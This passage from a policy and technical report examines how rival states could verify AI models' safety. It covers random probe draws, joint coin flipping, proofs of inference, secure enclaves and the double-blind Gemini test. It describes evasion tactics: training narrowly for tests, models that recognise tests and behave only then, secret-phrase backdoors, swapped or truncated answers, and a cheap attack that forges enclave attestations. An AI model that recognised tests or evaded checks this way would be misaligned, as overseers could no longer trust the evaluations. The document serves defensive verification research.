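If the verifier publishes its six kinds, the developer trains the model narrowly. Compared with broad training, this raises the model's score by 10 points but makes the model 10 points worse for society.

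Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test can rule this out. For any such test that leaves out part of F, they construct an important task that the test omits and on which a different model would do best. The developer has no reason to choose that model. The theorem does not show that every fixed test fails badly, and one that leaves out little of importance may do little harm.

### What one random draw achieves

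Suppose the verifier keeps its six kinds secret and tests the model on one of them, drawn at random. A developer that thinks all ten are equally likely expects 70% from narrow training and 80% from broad training, so it trains broadly, even though the verifier could not test for four of the ten.

The general result compares the developer's chosen model with the best one for society. The developer picks the model with the highest expected score according to its own beliefs, π, about which tasks may come up. If those beliefs matched society's weights, it would pick the best model for society. The loss from its choice is therefore limited by how far the two differ:

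loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π)

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, which is 1 if scores run from 0 to 1. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. Slightly more careful arithmetic in the same proof replaces 4B with 2B, which makes the bound informative for distances below a half. If the developer in the example knows which six kinds the verifier can test, the distance is 0.4. The tighter bound then allows a loss of up to 80 points, although the actual loss is only 10.

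Secrecy helps in this game only if the developer overestimates what the verifier can test. Nobody can easily check what a developer believes, and a developer that correctly guesses the six kinds will train narrowly whether or not the verifier draws at random.

Publishing the rules removes the developer's uncertainty about the probe distribution. The developer's expected score on a random draw is the same as on the whole distribution, so the draw creates no extra reason to train on anything outside that distribution. The rules therefore have to cover all ten kinds of harm. The advantage of drawing at random is that a few hundred probes can stand in for a collection too large to run in full, and the developer cannot safely neglect any substantial part of that collection.

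Hiding more of a test does not always make it better. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six AI developers, their customers, funders and a regulator. Switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. The researchers present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and its outcomes depend partly on weights they chose by hand.

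### Precision and leakage

A score from one task is very noisy, so a verifier would normally draw several. If it draws k tasks from a large collection, the variance of the average score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across tasks. For a model that passes 90% of pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is 30 percentage points with one task and 3 points with 100.

Drawing more tasks also shows the developer more of what the verifier tests. After t rounds of k tasks, the developer has seen kt of them, and Truong and colleagues bound the resulting loss:

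loss ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

Here |F| is the number of tasks in F. The fraction measures how much of the developer's belief comes from the tasks it has seen rather than its starting view. With 10,000 tasks in F and 100 per round, the bound is 4% of B after one round and 36% after ten. From the 34th round, the developer has seen more than |F|/3 tasks, so the bound exceeds B and gives no information.

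| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Bound after 10 rounds | Last round with an informative bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 0.4% of B | 3,333 |
| 10 | 9.5 points | 4% of B | 333 |
| 100 | 3 points | 36% of B | 33 |
| 400 | 1.5 points | none | 8 |

The formula assumes that the developer knows every task in F and starts with a correct view of how much each matters. It also assumes that this view changes slowly, as though the developer had already seen 10,000 tasks. If that number were only 1,000, the bound would become uninformative in the fourth round. The formula does not separately count what a developer may learn from its scores.

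In another respect the formula is pessimistic, because it allows for tasks that are a very poor guide to what matters. If the verifier draws tasks in proportion to their importance, a developer that learns the distribution learns what society wants from the model. Leaking the distribution does harm only to the extent that the distribution fails to reflect what matters, which is why a test with published rules can work.

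### Updating the task set

A verifier can also correct the distribution it draws tasks from as it discovers gaps. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for gaps using reports of failures in real use and audits of which languages, formats and skills the tests cover. In their model, the verifier finds one gap per round and shifts a share ρ of its draws towards tasks near that gap.

The effect of the original mismatch is then multiplied by (1 − ρ) each round. At a correction rate of 10%, it halves in about seven rounds and falls to a tenth of its original size in 22. Some error remains, because each correction concentrates on one area and can overshoot.

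Truong and colleagues tested these predictions in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They used 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question depends on them. They then built a game with 400 tasks. The verifier knew only the 90 tasks that depended on four of the skills, and the developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight.

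When the verifier published its tasks, the developer neglected four of the eight skills, however many tasks were published. When the verifier drew tasks in secret, the developer came close to the best result for society if it knew enough tasks to train on and they covered all eight skills. The benefit shrank when the known tasks covered fewer skills. Over 200 repeated rounds, the loss kept growing if the verifier never updated its tasks, and it grew faster when the verifier drew more tasks per round. With correction rates of 10% and 20%, the loss rose at first and then declined.

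The simulation shows that the mathematics works under fairly realistic relationships between tasks. It is much weaker evidence about real developers, because the simulated developer could only train honestly and did whatever maximised its expected score. Another limitation is that the questions tested knowledge, whereas a model's willingness to cause harm may not break down into a few stable skills.

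Truong and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for the number of tasks per round:

k = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

With 10,000 tasks, a correction rate of 10% and the model above, the formula gives a test of about ten tasks. The score would then have a standard error of 9.5 points, which makes it of little use for a safety decision. The number is so low because the formula adds the variance, a squared error, directly to the loss from leakage. In one of the simulations, the formula gave about 12 when the best number was 34, although the results were similar over a wide range.

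Real test makers may be slow to correct their tests. According to the paper, HELM, a widely used benchmark collection from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### How many draws a verdict needs

An average score can hide rare failures, and for some kinds of misconduct a verifier wants to know that failures are very rare. If a model fails on a share p of the probe distribution, the chance that n independent draws all miss the failures is

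(1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1%, 300 draws find nothing 4.9% of the time. A verifier that sees no failures in 300 draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Each tenfold reduction in the rate needs about ten times as many draws:

| Failure rate to rule out | Draws without a failure, 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
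| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The size of the collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. These figures assume that the scoring catches every failure. If a judge misses one failure in ten, ruling out a 1% rate takes 332 draws.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects some fairly safe models. A model that fails one probe in a thousand has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 draws. The states could use more draws and allow a few failures, but they would have to set the pass mark beforehand to avoid arguing about each result.

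These figures describe the failure rate under the agreed distribution. Suppose 1% of the distribution consists of long conversations in which the model has tools, and the model fails half of them. Its overall failure rate is then 0.5%, and a test of 300 draws would miss the problem 22% of the time. A verifier that reserves ten draws for this category would miss it about once in a thousand tests. The rules should therefore set a minimum number of draws for each important category.

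If the distribution contains no conversations that would expose a problem, no number of draws will reveal it. Random sampling is also weak against an opponent that can choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues describe how a developer could confine false entries in its training records to a few steps, which a random sample would probably miss. A model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase would also pass, unless the rules happened to generate that phrase.

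### A random number that neither side controls

If the verifier makes the draw alone, the other state may suspect it of picking the hardest probes, and if the model's owner makes the draw, the verifier may suspect the owner of picking the easiest. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, solved the simplest version of this problem, in which a divorced couple in different cities flip a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car.

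Alice and Bob agree on a one-way function. It is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and it never gives the same result for two different numbers. Alice picks a number, puts it through the function and sends Bob the result. Bob guesses whether the number is odd or even. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob repeats the calculation to check that she has not changed it. Bob cannot do better than chance, and Alice cannot switch numbers after hearing his guess.

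The result Alice sends first is a commitment. Laur (2008), in *A Crash Course to Coin Flipping*, gives a more general version in which both sides contribute a random bit. One side commits to its bit, the other announces its own, and then the first opens the commitment. The outcome is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. If either side chose at random, the outcome is random too.

Two states can do the same with 256 bits at once and use the result as a seed, a number from which a program derives all its random choices. With four bits, for example, contributions of 0110 and 1010 give a seed of 1100. The commitment only has to hide the first state's number until the second state announces its own, which may take less than a minute.

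The guarantee fails if one side can stop early. The side that opens its commitment last learns the outcome first, and if it dislikes the result, it can claim a technical fault and ask to start again. In the invented example at the start, an unsafe model passes a secret test 30% of the time, so with three attempts it has a 66% chance of passing at least once.

Blum has both sides sign their messages so that a judge can identify a cheat and order an unfinished coin flip to be completed. States may not have a judge that both accept, but they can reduce the problem by having the verifier commit first and open last, because the verifier cannot easily tell whether the model will do well on a particular set of probes. The agreement should also count a test as failed if the owner abandons it, and as passed if the verifier does.

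### A protocol for two states

A test between two states could combine these parts as follows:

1. The states publish the probe distribution, including the program that generates the probes, the number of draws from each category, the scoring rules and the pass mark.
2. The owner publishes a commitment to the model's weights and to everything else that shapes its answers, such as its standing instructions, tools and settings.
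3. The verifier commits to a random number. The owner announces its own number, the verifier opens its commitment, and both calculate the seed.
4. The published program turns the seed into a list of probes.
5. The committed model answers the probes, and the owner provides evidence that no other model did.
6. The states open the record of the test, so that anyone permitted to see it can repeat the draw and check the scores.

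The owner must commit to the model before anyone knows the seed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes the same order for checking training runs under an international agreement. A developer publishes fingerprints of its calculations during training, and an auditor signs the last one to freeze the record. They open the seed only after the auditor signs, and it determines which steps will be checked.

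The probes selected for such a test do not exist until the model's weights are fixed, so no one can train the model on them beforehand. A leak after the test matters little, because the next test will draw new probes. FrontierMath, by contrast, permanently loses value when a developer receives its problems. The design allows the model's owner to practise on any number of probes from the published program.

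Both states have to get the same list of probes from the same seed. This is easy if the program fills in templates, but harder if it uses a language model. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that a model's calculations can vary slightly with the software and with the number of requests it handles at once, and one changed word can alter everything that follows. Software can remove this variation with a modest slowdown, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put at 1.6% to 8.2% for training a 7-billion-parameter model. With an adaptive auditor such as Petri, the seed can fix the starting situations but not the whole conversation, which also depends on the tested model's answers.

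Repeated tests need a limit. Otherwise, an owner that fails can make a trivial change, commit to the "new" model and get another draw, which gives it the same advantage as an owner that can restart. The states could require more draws after each failure or publish the number of attempts with the result.

### Showing that the committed model answered

The owner sees the probes as soon as both states know the seed, and could then have a safer model or even a person answer them. The verifier needs evidence that the committed weights produced each answer, but the owner will not hand the weights over. One solution is the secure enclave that Trask and colleagues propose, which requires both sides to trust the hardware.

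A cryptographic proof avoids the need for trusted hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could prove that a model with a given fingerprint achieved a given test score, without revealing its weights. At the time this was practical only for tiny models. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, the proof took 46 minutes per token.

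Proofs of inference are now feasible for much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The company suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Solberg's system, Sable, covers smaller models but checks more of each reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs less computation. The owner commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, and the verifier checks a few randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input.

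| Method | Largest language model in the trials | What it checks | Hides the weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | One token per proof | Yes | 46 minutes per token |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | One token per proof by default | Yes | 70 to 95 times ordinary use |
| Sable | 32 billion | The whole reply | No | 41 to 50 times ordinary use |
| Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion | Random parts of the calculation | No | Milliseconds |

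The figure for FlashProve's cost comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The other details about it come from Solberg, who developed the competing system. He notes that FlashProve does not check how the model chose among likely words, and that it accepts a reply cut short as valid. An owner could therefore cut off an answer just before it became harmful. Sable checks where the reply stopped and requires any random choices to follow from a seed that the owner did not pick. The states could derive that seed from their joint seed.

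Using Sable in an inspection would cost little. A proof for one request of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents. At that rate, 300 probes of the same length would take about eight hours and cost about $19, and 2,995 probes would take about three days and cost about $192. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more, but the states could divide the work among many processors.

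Confidentiality is a harder problem. Sable's proofs reveal some information about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Seven tests of 2,995 probes each would exceed that number. Anchuri and colleagues' method also reveals parts of the model, and its main guarantee covers only swapping in a model that behaves very differently. An owner might instead swap in a lightly retrained copy that differs mainly on harmful requests, which could be harder to detect.

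Sable and FlashProve also prove the behaviour of a converted model that calculates only with whole numbers. For one of Sable's models, the converted version's most likely next token matched the original's in 86.3% of cases. Two other converted models came within 2 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. These results don't show that a converted model refuses the same requests as the original, so the states should either deploy the converted model or compare how the two versions behave.

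A proof of this kind shows that the committed model took the test, but not that the owner uses the same model afterwards. South and colleagues suggest that a user could later pick any of a model's answers and demand a proof that it came from weights with the same fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, which they thought would take one to five years to develop. Both ideas need access to the rival's normal operations, and neither would reveal a model running on computers that the verifier does not know about.

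### Improvement or specialisation

If the rules are public, the developer will train on tests generated from them. Truong and colleagues treat such training as real improvement. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) starts from the less favourable assumption that each model has a hidden quality and its developer can raise its score by training specifically for the benchmark. Training for a randomised safety test could produce real improvement or only a higher score, depending mainly on how broad the rules are.

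The experiments on safety training suggest that a single generator is too narrow. Anthropic's training on near-copies of its blackmail scenarios had a narrow effect, and a joint seed would not have exposed this, because any new scenario drawn from the same source would have resembled the training data. Training towards several varied benchmarks generalised better, so the rules should combine several independently written generators with different formats, languages and kinds of temptation.

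A verifier can check whether the rules are broad enough by keeping a few private tests that follow none of them. If a model does well on random draws but badly on the private tests, its training has probably been too narrow. The verifier would struggle to use this result as proof of a violation, since the owner never agreed to those tests, but would have a reason to ask for broader rules.

Publishing the rules also makes a test easier to recognise. The owner can generate millions of examples from them and train the model to behave well whenever it sees something similar, much as Volkswagen's software behaved well when it detected published driving cycles. Committing to the weights doesn't prevent this, because the committed weights already contain this behaviour. Drawing more probes doesn't help either, because they all share the same recognisable features. The states could make recognition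 harder by drawing some probes from records of the model's ordinary work, if the owner had committed to those records beforehand and was willing to let the verifier see them.

The two states also have to agree on what the distribution covers, and they may care about different harms. One might worry most about help with biological weapons, and the other about cyberattacks or political manipulation. They could each write half the rules and draw equally from both halves. A model that fails 1% of one state's probes would then fail at least 0.5% of all the probes, so detecting it with 95% confidence would take at most 598 draws instead of 299. The extra draws are a small burden, and the states would not have to agree on how much each harm matters, although each would still have to accept the other's probes as fair.

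Updating the rules may be harder than writing them. In the game, the verifier can fill a gap as soon as it finds one. Under an agreement, it may need the consent of a rival whose model benefits from the gap, and by asking, it reveals where it has found a weakness. To avoid renegotiating each time, the states could let each side add a limited number of categories a year to its own half, with enough notice for the other to check that the questions are valid.

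## The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Randomly drawn probes stay secret only until the test begins, because whoever runs the model can then read them. A verifier with a private bank of probes therefore uses up part of it with each test. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a way to avoid this. Google's model ran on Google's own computers, in a setup designed to prevent Google from reading the questions and the testers from copying the weights. The partners call it a double-blind evaluation.

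### One model and two testers

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became generally available in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it "frontier class", which is generous for a small model that was a year old by then. But it was a commercial product with secret weights, so both sides had something real to protect.

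The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that managed the test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two runs. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026, ran the first with prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

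AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Its first version has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories, all written by people. MLCommons keeps the prompts private and holds some in reserve to replace those that are no longer useful (MLCommons, 2026). But its usual procedure still exposes prompts to developers. Thousands of harmful requests would trigger a company's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges a channel that lets them through, and the company then knows which requests belong to a test.

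For the double-blind test, AVERI used the reserve set, which no model had processed before. The suppliers had written these prompts under non-disclosure agreements. The prompts covered chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them.

The partners published the method but no scores. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

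Without scores, outsiders can't tell whether secrecy made a difference. AVERI could have tested this by running the model on reserve prompts and on AILuminate prompts that developers had already received, then publishing the difference in scores.

### How the enclave works

Chip makers designed secure enclaves for customers who rent a computer from a cloud company they do not fully trust. The enclave has to stop the company from reading the customer's data. It also has to stop the company from running a different program and passing off the results as genuine. Trask and colleagues extended this protection to two parties who share a machine and distrust each other. From the chip factory to the final shutdown, the process works like this:

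1. The chip maker burns unique secret numbers into each processor at the factory. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. The processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory. No software can read this key, including the cloud company's.
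3. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. Engineers call this measurement.
4. The processor signs the fingerprints. This signed report is the attestation. Each party sends a fresh random number for the report to include, so the operator cannot reuse an old one, and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects.
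5. The owner uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester uploads the prompts and the code for the test. They encrypt everything with a public key that appears in the attestation, so only that enclave can read it.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The enclave puts the prompts to the model and sends the answers to whichever party they agreed on beforehand, or to both.
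8. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key, which leaves any remaining data unreadable.

The pilot used an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the model's calculations. The GPU produces its own attestation and exchanges encrypted data with the Intel chip.

The fingerprints describe the software as it was when it loaded. An administrator who can still log in could change it afterwards, so an enclave needs an operating system without a keyboard, screen or remote login.

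Reviewing the code could expose trade secrets, so OpenMined lets each party black out parts of its code. A program called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A language model is largely a long series of standard operations, such as adding and multiplying arrays of numbers. Its owner can therefore hide how it combines these operations, and the tester can still be fairly sure that the hidden code cannot send the prompts out of the enclave.

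The approved list protects the secrecy of the prompts but does not guarantee honest answers. Hidden code that uses only permitted arithmetic could still run a second, safer model or add stricter instructions for the test.

Running a model in an enclave slows it by less than 5%, according to Trask and colleagues, who take the figure from NVIDIA's measurements of the H100, not from the pilot. Cryptographic proofs with Sable or FlashProve need no trusted chip, but they make running a model take at least 40 times as much computation.

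### The rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined had tried an earlier version of the test in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes that trial, which used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

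Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The machine took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to load the files, run the model and return the results, and people spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on what it should do.

The tester in 2024 could see the model's whole architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model. The 2026 test addressed this by blacking out code. But the human work did not get easier, and Trask's team still names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Two hostile governments would presumably take much longer over both than a research institute and a company that wanted the test to succeed.

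### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues report that the pilot fell short of its design in several ways. Rebuilding Flash-Lite entirely from functions in open-source libraries was too large a job, so some of Google's own code ran in the enclave without full inspection and outside the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this, but had to trust that the code did not copy the prompts.

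A second gap concerned the operating system, Google's Confidential Space. A fingerprint is useful only if the tester knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, anyone could build the system from its public source code and get the same fingerprint. A single honest outsider who got a different one could then expose a substitution. Confidential Space's source code is public, and outsiders have validated its build process, but nobody outside Google can reproduce a build because each one includes private signing keys.

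Google's services also signed and checked the attestation report, so Google made the model, owned the machine and vouched for the enclave. These roles were more separate in a 2024 test for Anthropic, in which Microsoft ran the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation.

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave. In the pilot, the cloud company was also the tested party, so Google would have needed only a chip maker's help. The argument is still fairly convincing between companies, because Intel and NVIDIA also sell to Google's competitors and would be risking a great deal of business by helping one customer see some safety prompts.

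The size of the model was another limit. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud offers confidential H100s only on a machine type with a single 80 GB GPU. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 GB and would need at least 13 such GPUs.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the direct links between H100s are unencrypted, so data has to take a slower route through the main processor. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these links too, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). In larger clusters, though, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model even if their content is unreadable.

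### A thousand-dollar attack

Intel and AMD do not claim that their enclaves fully withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such an attack for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. The exception had seemed minor when researchers put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000.

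The researchers inserted a device between the processor and a memory module and recorded the traffic. The data was encrypted, but Intel's method always encrypts a given value at a given memory address the same way, so repeated values are recognisable. When the processor signs an attestation, it looks up a series of table entries determined by its secret key. They matched the encrypted entries to work out which ones it had used, and recovered the key from a single signature.

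They could use this key to sign a report for any software on any machine, and the report would pass as coming from a genuine Intel enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer, while the actual work ran unprotected.

A developer that did this in an AI test could read every prompt and choose which model answered. The verifier would see a valid signature and send its questions to an ordinary computer. It might keep using the same bank for years without knowing the developer had a copy. Comparing the bank with a reserve set kept out of the enclave could reveal the leak.

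Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors with a software update. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from machines in places known to be secure, such as a trusted cloud company's data centre. This protects against physical tampering by outsiders, but not by a state that owns the building where its own model is being tested.

The GPU is harder to assess because much of its design is secret. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to infer what the H100's security components do from patents and from the messages that pass between them. They explain that the GPU has to hold code and data unencrypted in its own memory while it works. To read that memory directly, an attacker would have to open the chip's package, which would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not claim to protect against this either. The GPU also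 depends on the main processor's enclave, so anyone who breaks into that enclave undermines the protection of both.

Scher and Thiergart had already warned in their 2024 review that existing hardware might not be secure enough for states to test each other's models. They argued that NVIDIA had not designed its protection for advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips had not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in them. They were unsure how hard the chips would be to subvert. If the flaws could not be fixed, they thought states might have to wait several years for a test they could trust.

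### Whose chips and whose building

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a test between the United States and China would start from an unequal position. The choice of building then decides which side's secrets are most exposed to an operator that can forge an attestation:

| Where the test runs | China tests an American model | The United States tests a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
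| United States | American operator could read China's prompts | American operator could copy China's weights |
| China | Chinese operator could copy America's weights | Chinese operator could read America's prompts |

Each state would probably insist on keeping its model at home, since frontier weights cost far more to produce than a set of prompts. The verifier's prompts would then be the main secret at risk. Housing the machine in a third country would put it outside both states' control, but both would have to trust the host.

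Using a neutral building would not remove the need to trust the chips. The lowest layers of software in an Intel or AMD processor are closed, so users have to trust the maker. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are identical for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot prepare a special version for one victim. A government that suspects the chip maker's own government has less reason to be reassured, because a weakness in every chip would expose its secrets too.

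Using Chinese chips instead would only make the other state suspicious. The two states could run the same test on both countries' hardware and compare the results, which would make a result harder to fake. But the prompts and weights could then leak from either machine.

Whoever hosts the enclave can also switch it off. This is less of a problem than stopping the joint random draw early, because the answers are encrypted and the model's owner cannot easily tell when stopping would help.

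### Hardware designed for rivals

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would not depend on trusting the operator. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it and sign statements about it.

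If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate mechanism would wipe the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Because the memory would be inside the enclosure, an attacker could not insert a recording device like the one in *TEE.fail* without triggering this mechanism.

The design would be open source so that both states could examine it, and they would jointly monitor the supply chain to check that the factory had built the chip as designed. They would also have to agree on who could update the software, since an update might remove the protection. Petrie and colleagues describe several arrangements, from control by the chip's owner to approval by a group of states. Two wary states might prefer a version that can only verify claims and does not accept forced updates.

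In a double-blind test, the device would show each side only the final result. It could also issue signed records of how a model was trained and where it later ran. These records could link the tested model to the one in use, which the pilot's enclave could not do by itself.

None of this exists as a finished product. Petrie and colleagues call their mechanisms rough sketches and accept that early versions may be less secure. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They estimated two to five years for the broader approach, which might need new chips. If the hardware is not ready in time, they suggest that inspectors could watch the developer run the tests. But inspectors with access to the code are themselves a security risk, and they may struggle to confirm that they are seeing the right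 model.

### The model in the enclave and the model in use

Even a perfectly secure enclave would not show that the owner uses the same model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the deployed model in enclaves too. Each enclave would sign a fingerprint of the weights and code, and an inspector would compare the fingerprint from the test with the one from ordinary use. They think this would take one to four years to develop. It would also require a state to run its model on approved machines all the time.

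A tester can check a product like Flash-Lite more simply by sending expendable prompts to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers, much as Fonseca Rivera's team did to detect swapped models. This doesn't work for an unreleased or military model, because there is no public service to compare with.

If the owner uses enclaves only for tests, the developer can tell from the enclave that a test is taking place. The developer would not need detection software like Volkswagen's, because it prepares the code for the test.

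The method also suits fixed lists of prompts better than adaptive tests. An auditor like Petri, which writes new prompts in response to the model's answers, would have to run inside the enclave or exchange messages with it throughout the test. Scher and Thiergart note that some tests require retraining the model or examining its internal activity. The two sides would then have to agree on much more code and on exactly what the tester may see.

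### Prompts that the developer cannot judge

Google could not tell whether AVERI's prompts were fair, relevant or free of mistakes. MLCommons is building a system to provide some assurance of this without showing the prompts. The system will record who wrote each prompt and why, check that all 12 categories stay well covered, and use item response theory to find prompts that no longer separate good models from bad. MLCommons also cites BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, which gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5 across 26 benchmarks. These are reasonable signs of quality, but a rival state would have to trust MLCommons's records instead of examining the prompts itself.

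Grading raises the same difficulty. MLCommons cites an estimate by Messing (2026) that graders' disagreement over particular items accounts for 44% to 61% of the variation in safety measurements. A developer that has seen neither the prompt nor the answer cannot dispute a grade. In a test between states, the model's owner might therefore reject any bad result.

The enclave also did nothing to prevent training aimed at the test. AILuminate's categories are public, and MLCommons provides practice prompts, so a developer can train its model on requests similar to those in the test.

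## Neutral custodians and jointly written tests

If a state let a rival test its model with hidden prompts, as Google let AVERI do, the questions might be poor and the grades disputed. A hostile verifier could also invent a failure, by calling a harmless answer dangerous or reporting an exchange that never took place. A signed record from an enclave would expose an invented exchange, but it would not settle whether an answer was dangerous.

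The states could reduce these risks by publishing more about the test. They could also give the probes to a custodian, a third party that both sides trust to hold them.

### Public design and private content

In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private, including its questions and answer keys, and making its design public. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board, for example, publishes detailed specifications for the SAT and studies of how well its scores predict university grades, so a university can judge the test without seeing the current questions.

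Truong and colleagues would keep scoring thresholds private, arguing from the case of Chatbot Arena that a known ranking formula invites gaming. Two rival states would need to publish more, because a state is unlikely to accept a verdict under a rule it has never seen. The verifier would have to publish what counts as a failure and where the pass mark lies, and keep only the probes and their individual marking notes secret.

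A public design also does not prove that the hidden probes follow it. A verifier could publish a balanced list of hazards and then fill the bank with trick questions, so someone other than the verifier has to read the probes.

Private companies already hold secret tests, but some have conflicts of interest. Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, ranks models on undisclosed questions and also sells training data to developers. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale's customers gain an advantage if the data resembles the test tasks, even if no question leaks. They also warn that an evaluator that sells access or advice may shape a test to suit its clients. OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath problems raised a similar concern. Scale takes precautions, such as excluding models that may have been exposed to its prompts through an API, but outsiders cannot check the results.

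### NIST's face-recognition tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has no products to promote. In its Face Recognition Vendor Test, any company can submit software, and NIST runs every entry on the same images under the same conditions. NIST hides the images from the companies, often even after the test is over. Because NIST runs the software itself, it can reuse the images without revealing them, whereas a tester who sends prompts to a developer's API reveals them to the developer.

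NIST publishes its protocols and detailed results, including two error rates. Software makes a false match when it treats two people as the same person, and a false non-match when it treats two pictures of one person as different people. The second rate is essential because software that never declared a match would have no false matches, much as a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. NIST has also reported how errors differ between demographic groups.

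According to Truong and colleagues, people trust these results because NIST has no commercial stake and because researchers and other agencies scrutinise its methods. That makes NIST a good custodian between companies, but between the United States and China it would belong to one of the parties. The arrangement also depends on developers handing over their software, so a custodian for frontier AI models would probably have to use an enclave instead.

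### Chemical samples of undisclosed content

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) acts as a custodian among states that distrust each other. It sends samples from its investigations to national laboratories, which it chooses by testing them on samples whose content it does not disclose. These proficiency tests check the people who examine the evidence, not any state's weapons.

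The procedure comes mainly from OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) and OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998):

1. A laboratory prepares samples by adding known chemicals, called spiking chemicals. It also prepares blanks, which have the same background material without those chemicals.
2. The participants have 15 days to identify the chemicals. They must support each identification with at least two different techniques and attach the data.
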